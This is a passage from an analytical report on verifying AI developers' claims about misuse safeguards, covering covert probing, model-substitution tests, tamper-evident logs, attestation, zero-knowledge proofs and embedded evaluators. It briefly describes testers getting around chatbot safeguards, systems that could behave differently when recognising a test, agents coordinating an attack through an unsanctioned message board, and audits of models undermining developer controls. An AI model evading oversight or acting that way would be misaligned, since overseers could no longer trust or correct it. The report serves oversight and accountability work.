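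Security researchers are more likely to recognise what they find. In one espionage case in Anthropic's September report, operators, at least one of whom spoke Russian, stole data from Ukrainian and European targets, partly by taking over hotel WiFi. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published a report on the same method of theft in July. Microsoft's report gives readers some outside confirmation that such attacks took place, but they can't use it to work out how soon Anthropic spotted the operators or how many similar groups Anthropic has missed.

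Anthropic chose the cases in its report and says they are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. The company also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and attributes this partly to their safeguards. That may be true, but the company would report the same thing if attackers were using those models unnoticed.

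Outside cases would be more useful if somebody collected them independently and then asked the developer about all of them. Suppose police investigating online fraud seize the devices of 40 people who used the same company's chatbot in their crimes. They could ask the company which of the 40 accounts it had already flagged, and when. If it had flagged ten, its detection rate for offenders like these is about 25%. The company would still be answering from its own records, but it wouldn't have picked the cases, and police could compare its dates with any warnings or ban notices on the devices. Careless offenders would be overrepresented in the sample, and the company is probably also more likely to catch them, so its detection rate for all offenders could well be lower.

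Laws that require companies to report serious incidents could add incidents to such a collection, but only those that somebody has noticed. Whistleblowers and tipsters can fill some of the gaps, as happened with the contractors' stolen access.

This kind of evidence works best for fraud and cyberattacks, which are common and leave victims with logs, ransom notes and missing money. It works less well for biological weapons, because a person may spend months getting help with a pathogen before harming anyone. Until then, outsiders may have no victim, police file or threat report to help them check a developer's claim that it would have caught that person.

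## Whether the tested system is the one customers use

An evaluator tests one combination of model, filters and settings, while customers use whatever the developer is running when they log in. The two can differ from the start. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute non-public prototypes of its safeguards while they worked on GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. Testing prototypes is a sensible way to find weaknesses early, but somebody still has to confirm that the finished product has the same safeguards and that they stay switched on, which Stein-Perlman doubted.

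### How a correct test can mislead

Brundage and colleagues call one such error configuration drift. An audit describes the system as it was when tested, and the developer then changes something around the model. The developer might relax a filter's threshold, swap in another classifier, connect a new tool, or route some users' requests differently.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. An evaluator sends 200 dangerous requests and the classifier blocks 190, of which 30 score between 0.5 and 0.7. If customers complain about false alarms and the developer raises the threshold to 0.7, the classifier will miss 40 of the 200 instead of 10. Its miss rate on this set rises from 5% to 20%, although the model and the classifier are the same files the evaluator tested.

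Anthropic made a larger change in August, when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to the less capable Opus 5 instead. It then rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden topics and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research. Anthropic announced this change, so outsiders knew to test again, but a developer probably wouldn't announce a smaller one, such as moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

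The other error Brundage and colleagues describe is portfolio blindness, which means auditing the most visible or best-behaved product while the company runs something riskier elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological weapons classifiers for eleven months. Auditors who tested only Claude's public app during that time could have correctly reported that its classifiers worked.

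Companies also deliberately run versions with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also gives approved life scientists looser biology safeguards. Some models never reach customers. thezvi notes that the August Risk Report describes an internal model, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, companies have often not deployed safeguards on their internal models. Fewer people can use an internal model, which should reduce the risk of misuse, but "internal" can be a loose term. The setting that switched off the classifiers for about 50,000 contractors, for example, was meant for internal use.

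Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. That would work for changes the auditor hears about, but somebody has to check the running service to find the others.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Car regulators learned from Volkswagen that a product can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the emission controls only during the test. The company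 blamed technical problems until September 2015, when it admitted the deception. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The engineers needed only a car, a road and a way to measure exhaust emissions, so they could run the test without Volkswagen's records or permission. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by recognising an evaluator's account and applying stricter filters to it. There's no evidence that a leading developer has done this. Testing through an account the developer doesn't recognise would guard against it, and would also catch honest mistakes affecting the same access route.

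The comparison has limits, because a car stays much the same from one test to the next, while an AI service may change overnight.

### Probing from ordinary accounts

Outsiders come closest to testing the system customers use when they open an ordinary account and send dangerous requests without telling the company. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, either with explosives or on the electrical grid, in less than 12 hours each. The safeguards refused requests, removed text or suspended accounts, but GAO's staff got around them with common techniques.

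This is good evidence about the live services because the testers covertly used the same products as everyone else. It shows that the safeguards of that period did not reliably stop a persistent person from planning a conventional attack. It is weaker evidence about biological weapons, where the best-defended models have much stronger protection. GAO also says the information wasn't new, and it labels the services A to D in its results, so readers can't tell which company did worse.

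GAO published its results months after the tests, and by then the companies had probably changed their safeguards. Sending the same requests every week would reveal many such changes. In the threshold example, a tester who sent the 200 requests again would see 40 get through instead of 10, far more than chance would explain. Small changes are harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 3%, a tester would need about 3,800 independent requests in each round.

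The test requests cost little, but it is hard to keep the service treating the test accounts like those of ordinary customers. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky, so a tester who keeps using one account may soon be measuring how the service treats a suspected misuser. Repeatedly opening new accounts to avoid this makes the tester look like the people the company is trying to ban.

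Testers therefore need protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited such research, so researchers risked a ban or even legal action. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have voluntary promises from companies, established norms for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a similar safe harbour, meaning protection from punishment for good-faith testing of AI systems.

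One objection is that a misuser who gets caught will claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. Registering testers would make it easier to show their good faith, but if they register their accounts with the developer, the tests are no longer covert. They could instead give their names and planned requests to a government institute, which would vouch for them only if the developer banned them or complained.

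### Which model is answering

The model behind an API may not be the one that evaluators tested. Sometimes the developer discloses this, as when Fable 5 passes a biology question to Opus 5. But a provider can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to do this, such as using the cheaper model for only a random share of answers, or recognising benchmark questions and sending those to the real model.

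The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. If the allegation is true, those customers could have learned little from a safety test of Kimi about the system that answered them. They saw only the text of the answers and did not have Anthropic's records of the requests reaching Claude.

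Researchers have tried to detect substitution from the text alone. Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares a sample of the API's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model to test whether both could plausibly come from the same model. It needs many queries. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) builds on this idea and proposes a test intended to need fewer queries and be harder for a dishonest provider to evade.

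Honest providers complicate both tests because they choose different settings for the same model, such as the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these differences from substitution. It runs the claimed model on each answer and measures how surprising each token is to that model. If *sₜ* is the surprise at token *t*, *Hₜ* the surprise the model would expect there, and *σₜ²* the variance, the score for an answer is

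*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ²*)

If the claimed model wrote the answers, most should score near zero. A different temperature setting tends to shift all the scores, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers with unusually high scores. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many such answers suggest substitution.

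On 26 honest services, this test gave false alarms at most 7% of the time. When another model wrote one answer in ten, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on one GPU. The two older tests, when adjusted to tolerate the same variation among honest services, detected none of the main substitutions on short answers.

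But *API-TAIL* failed in one realistic setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The test never detected the substitute when it gave one answer in ten, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it gave one in four. The auditor also needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can run this test on open-weight models but not on Claude or GPT.

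For closed models, outsiders can more easily check whether anything has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends a one-token prompt and records the probabilities the API reports for a one-token answer. This can detect a single step of further training, but only some APIs report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts where the model is almost evenly split between possible next tokens, because a tiny change to the model can then change which one it outputs. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method, and its developers tried it on 131 services from 34 providers.

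An evaluator could run such a test before a release and repeat it afterwards, provided the settings stayed the same. A difference would show that something had changed, but not what had changed or whether it mattered. Finding no difference would be some evidence that the model was the same, but no evidence that the classifiers were still on, because a developer can switch off separate classifiers without changing the model that writes the answers.

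### Tamper-evident logs

An auditor usually needs the developer's logs to learn about the filters, so they need to know that nobody has edited the logs. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data gives a completely different hash. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the chain from there on. The developer gives an auditor the latest hash at regular intervals, such as every hour. If the auditor later reads the log, they can recompute the chain and compare it with the hashes they hold.

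The hashes take little storage, typically 32 bytes each, and the developer reveals no customer's conversation until an auditor has a reason to look. Storing the conversations themselves takes more space. If the developer deletes them for privacy, it can keep the hashes, but the auditor can no longer see what the filter did.

The method proves that nobody altered the log after its hash was deposited, but not that the entries were true when written or that the system logged every request. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the logging had stopped too. An auditor also needs an independent count of the model's answers, or seeded requests that should appear in the log.

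*KNOX* (2026) makes the log harder to bypass by tying it to the control itself. A monitor checks each action an AI agent proposes against every applicable rule and allows it only if it passes them all. The hardware signs a record of the verdict. Where a rule calls for judgement, an AI judge decides, and the record identifies the judge and includes its input and output. Testing is still needed to establish whether the judge was right.

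### Hardware attestation

The signature in such a system comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading or modifying it. When a program loads there, the hardware takes a hash of its code. It can then sign a statement, called an attestation, that a program with this hash is running. Anyone who knows the program's hash can check the statement against the manufacturer's or cloud provider's public key.

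Schnabl and colleagues used this in 2025 for Attestable Audits, which are meant to prove that the model a user is talking to has passed a particular audit. Jin, Duan and colleagues attest the filter instead in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). Their protected program passes a request through an AI agent and a published filter, then signs a hash of the request and the response together. This proves that a known program, including the filter, handled that request and produced that response. The researchers tried changing the filter's code, the attestation and the response, and the check caught all 210 attempts.

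Running inside the protected area made responses and filtering about a third slower on average. The machine cost $0.19 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mostly because it needed more memory. We can't infer much from either figure about a large AI service, because the machine didn't run any large models. It sent the text to other companies' APIs, including one for the filter model, Llama Guard 3, so users had to trust those APIs as well.

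A poor filter can also have a valid attestation. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the proof would be just as valid for the 46% it missed. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise it as proof of safety. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states the general point that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the program with the attested hash. Jin and colleagues publish the filter so that anyone can do this, but that also lets attackers practise on it. A developer could instead show the code to an auditor in confidence and publish only the hash, but then everyone else has to trust the auditor.

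*Crossroads* (2026) cites attacks on widely used chips that let the attacker forge attestations. Some attacks on this kind of hardware require physical access to the machine, which the developer or its cloud provider has.

Ensuring that attestation covers every response is harder for access controls than for most other uses. Jin and colleagues designed their system for users who want a filter and would complain if the proof were missing. Someone seeking help with a weapon would want an unfiltered answer and wouldn't report it. An attestation for one response doesn't show that the others went through the filter, so an auditor would have to compare the number of attestations with the number of answers on every route to the model. A stronger design would encrypt the model's weights and release the key only to a protected program that includes the filter. That copy of the model couldn't run without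 the filter, but the auditor would still have to account for every other copy.

Apple already uses attestation to protect privacy. Its Private Cloud Compute handles some AI requests from iPhones, and a phone sends data to a server only after the server proves that it is running software Apple has made public. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic report on using protected hardware to keep data secret while a model runs. No leading developer appears to give outsiders attestations that its misuse classifiers ran.

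### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data in it, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that a model with this fingerprint gives this output for this input. An evaluator could record the fingerprint of the model they tested and check later proofs against it, much as *NanoZK* (2026) checks a commitment against the announced model. The same method could prove that a classifier gave a request a certain score without the developer having to publish the classifier.

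Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow because the program has to turn every step of the model's arithmetic into equations and account for every intermediate value. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected the performance figures that developers of these systems report. They warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels and input lengths differ.

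| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Up to 174 tokens a minute | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute | CPU server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

The last row comes from a vendor's blog post. Its speed per token is about twenty times zkLLM's, on a model more than twice the size, and would be fast enough for a single conversation. Proving everything for a service with 10 million requests a day, each of 2,048 tokens, would still take about 93,000 GPUs running continuously at zkLLM's speed, or about 4,500 at Attestable's. Frontier models are presumably much larger than either of these two models.

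A developer might not need to prove every answer. It could put a hash of every request and answer in a tamper-evident log, and let an auditor pick 3,000 entries at random afterwards. At zkLLM's speed, proving those would take one GPU about 28 days. If all 3,000 proofs were valid, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the committed model or classifier had handled at least 99.9% of the logged requests. The developer would have to keep the inputs until the auditor chose, and the result wouldn't cover requests missing from the log.

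In the systems Xia and colleagues measured, the proof covers a version of the model converted to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, so a developer would have to serve customers the converted version or show that the differences don't matter. As with attestation, even a perfect proof that the classifier ran doesn't show that it recognises dangerous content.

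Proofs with weaker guarantees can be much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own protocol commits to a record of the model's internal activity in about 6 milliseconds, then opens small parts of that record for checking. Its proof is larger (at least 1.7 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM), and it relies on assumptions about how distinguishable different models' activity is rather than on standard cryptography. That may be enough to catch a provider that swaps models to save money, but it is less reassuring against a developer with the skill and motive to imitate the right activity. No leading developer appears to use either kind of proof in production.

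## Giving outside evaluators access to company records and staff

Letting evaluators into the company is simpler than cryptographic proof. They can search the records themselves and question the people who run the controls. Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving evaluators this kind of access in autumn 2026, though mostly to study how models behave rather than how well the companies stop misuse by customers.

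### What an evaluator could check from inside

In the earlier example, a developer says it banned 95% of flagged accounts within a day. An evaluator with access to the enforcement database could check a random sample of 59 flagged accounts, which one person could probably collect in a few days. If all 59 were banned within a day, the sample would support the claim, because there would be less than a 5% chance of that result if the true figure were 95% or lower. If the true figure were exactly 95%, about three of the 59 bans would take longer than a day, and the evaluator would need a larger sample.

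To check whether monitoring covers every route to a model, evaluators need to talk to staff as well as read records. Anthropic hadn't thought of its contractor platforms as a risk, so an evaluator who read only the documents Anthropic had prepared would probably have overlooked them too. An evaluator who asked the engineers running those platforms which classifiers were on might have found the gap months earlier.

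Internal messages would help evaluators check claims about response times. They can show that somebody noticed a problem days before the start date given in the official incident report. Staff also usually write them without an evaluator in mind, so they are harder for a company to slant than a summary prepared for a review.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One example is whether a company's monitors cover all deployments. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the contractor gap is good evidence that the argument is right.

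METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a trial of this kind of access in the summer. Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents had coordinated their attack through an unsanctioned message board. The visit shows that outsiders can investigate a known incident from inside a company, but because OpenAI already knew about this one, we can't infer how many incidents a company misses.

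### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their reports.

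Removing the company's veto over publication is a real change. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under older terms. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked publication of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had no assurance beforehand that an unfavourable review would appear.

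Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and it is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
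|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
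| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the limits on what Transluce can see and publish. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Its team will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

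Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This seems reasonable for misuse controls, because attackers could learn from a report which route has no classifier and use it. The delay would need a time limit, or the company could postpone a report by fixing the problem slowly.

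Several researchers thought OpenAI had offered much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. One of its managers said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they assess. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's voluntary decision to bring in credible partners, but agreed that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

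### How METR corrected a survey result

In spring 2026, before any of these agreements, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* showed what even modest access can reveal. It examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

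Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document with the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. The two organisations discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. METR also used Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions it had asked during an earlier review.

The Risk Report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five participants had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misread the question or changed their minds. But it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

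METR also found that the survey's lowest answer option was a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which may have biased the results downwards. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had received only summaries of them.

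METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after about three weeks, and two finished versions of the review after about seven weeks. The second version assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and describe the improvements to the tools as "modest", a word Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model rather than on the survey. It also noted that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR could use this evidence because Anthropic's claim was about what the model could do. If the survey had instead been the main evidence that reviewers rarely missed a dangerous conversation, METR would have had no such tests to rely on.

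### When the company redacts the evidence

The METR team with greater access reported its findings on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

The team's access revealed how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI research speedup was to a factor of two, which readers of the public report couldn't have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version, released in August, said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's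 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

But readers can't check much of METR's own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

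So even if METR has verified a claim, its readers can't judge the evidence themselves. They can trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a rival could learn a lot from data about which research methods work. That reason would justify much less secrecy about misuse controls, because a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that reviewers looked at 90% of alerts within a day. An attacker could use the wording of a request that got past the controls, but an evaluator can leave out the wording and still publish how many requests it tested and how many the controls missed.

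### What evaluators can publish from conversations with staff

Apollo's agreement has a stricter rule for anything its team learns by talking to OpenAI employees. Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

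Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in October. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing, Apollo needs a signed statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said. Readers would know that Apollo couldn't confirm something about the monitor, but not whether the monitor was ever off, or for how long.

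There is a good argument for requiring more than one person's word, since the engineer may misremember or have confused two systems, and auditors don't accept staff's word alone that a control works. But OpenAI's rule also applies to evidence that a control failed. An auditor who heard from an engineer that a control was broken wouldn't have to wait for management to agree before taking that into account.

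The rule could also make published findings too favourable, even if nobody lies. A company will presumably be more willing to sign a statement that a monitor worked than one that it didn't. Apollo's right to disclose refusals partly corrects for this, particularly if readers count an unexplained refusal against the company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. It works best if Apollo can say precisely what the refused statement was about. "OpenAI declined to confirm that the monitor ran throughout October" is much more useful than "OpenAI declined one request".

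The agreement also restricts whom Apollo can talk to. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. An employee who wants to report an embarrassing problem may still decide not to, because the company will know about the conversation before it happens.

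*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. This right is probably the most valuable protection in any of the OpenAI agreements because it stops readers from mistaking a restricted investigation for a complete one, though it can't recover missing findings.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

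Before OpenAI or Anthropic had published terms, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the chief executive of Transluce. They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, control what they write, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
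- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, terms and evidence, after only a time-limited process for redacting sensitive material, and speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
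- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI meets some of these conditions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, controls its own report and can reach a board committee. Its access falls well short, though, and it can't publish anything about internal-only models. The pilot still has some value, but these gaps limit what readers can conclude from a favourable report.

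Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership with Accenture in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and a new business group would sell services built around it. The letter says evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate, and this partnership looks significant. Anthropic's own test, that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it, is easier for a large firm to pass. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but it would still have a reason to avoid a report that embarrassed Anthropic.

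Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also unusual because its main audience is the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't designed mainly to help outsiders verify anything.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent, even though it takes no payment for its evaluations. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR staff to withdraw. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

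The second objection is stronger. In its reviews, METR has criticised Anthropic's survey and disputed how the company described its own speed, so friendships evidently haven't stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment, even though METR received more access than it had expected. A bank can't normally refuse its supervisor's requests.

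### Why misuse controls are mostly out of scope

None of this work has yet tested claims about how well a company catches customers who misuse its models. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". The monitoring systems that Apollo will examine look for models working against OpenAI, not for customers trying to build weapons. METR's November reports on Anthropic are about the speed of AI research.

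Accenture is the most likely exception, because its arrangement with Anthropic includes safeguard testing. SecureBio would also be well qualified to examine biological misuse. But an evaluator can test safeguards thoroughly by attacking them, as people did in the bounties, without seeing any ban records or logs of real traffic.

User privacy is the best reason for withholding some of those records. The open letter calls for very broad access but exempts customers' sensitive data. A company could therefore meet every condition in the letter and still withhold the conversations evaluators need to estimate a miss rate.

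Much of the work doesn't require reading conversations, though. Evaluators can use counts and timestamps to compare answers with classifier verdicts or to measure how long account bans take, and seeded requests contain no customer's words. To estimate the miss rate, evaluators might read a sample of conversations on a company computer after names and account details have been removed, although conversations can identify people in other ways.

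Companies also worry that evaluators will fail to protect their secrets. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and tried to reach internal data through an accidentally exposed connection in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Its confidentiality rules restrict information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names (METR, 2026). Letting evaluators work on company devices, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do, further reduces the risk of a leak. That risk is therefore a better reason to keep records on the premises than to withhold them from evaluators.

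Access is also of little use without a precise claim to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, is mainly concerned about humans losing control of AI, a risk that researchers haven't settled how to measure. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

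Misuse controls are easier in this respect. For example, if OpenAI's claim that its monitoring covers all of ChatGPT agent's traffic were false, an evaluator with the right records could show it. Apollo's pilot is also a useful model because it starts from four stated claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator could test a similar operational claim about customers, such as "between January and March, no route gave users answers that a classifier hadn't checked".

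A company would have to agree to give evaluators this access and supply the records. Under the present agreements, evaluators can ask for more access and, in some cases, publish that the company refused, but they can't make it hand over a log.

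## What regulators can demand and punish

Government officials can get evidence by ordering a company to hand over a log and fining it if it refuses. They can also punish the company for lying about what happened in its service, without collecting the log. This gives everyone else some reason to believe a statement they can't check, because a lie could cost the company money.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Claims they reach | What the authority can test for itself |
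|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Both kinds | The model directly; the live service mainly through information it requests |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Both kinds, if they concern catastrophic risk | Nothing under SB 53 itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Both kinds, if they concern catastrophic risk | No explicit testing power, but the regulator can write further rules |
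| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Both kinds | Nothing |

### When a fine can replace a check

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue learns that one of its classifiers often fails and would cost $30 million to fix. The company could avoid that cost by falsely saying that the classifier works. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single lie would save the company money even if the state were certain to catch it. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million, so lying would lose the company money on average if the chance of that fine were above 5%.

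The real calculation is more complicated, because several false statements could count as several violations, customers might leave, and many executives would rather not lie. But the chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine, and it differs between capability claims and operational claims. Anyone with access to a model might expose a false capability claim, while a false operational claim may come to light only if an employee talks, an official demands the records, or something goes badly wrong. Fines also do little to prevent honest errors, because a company that doesn't know about a gap in its monitoring has no reason to fear a penalty for denying it.

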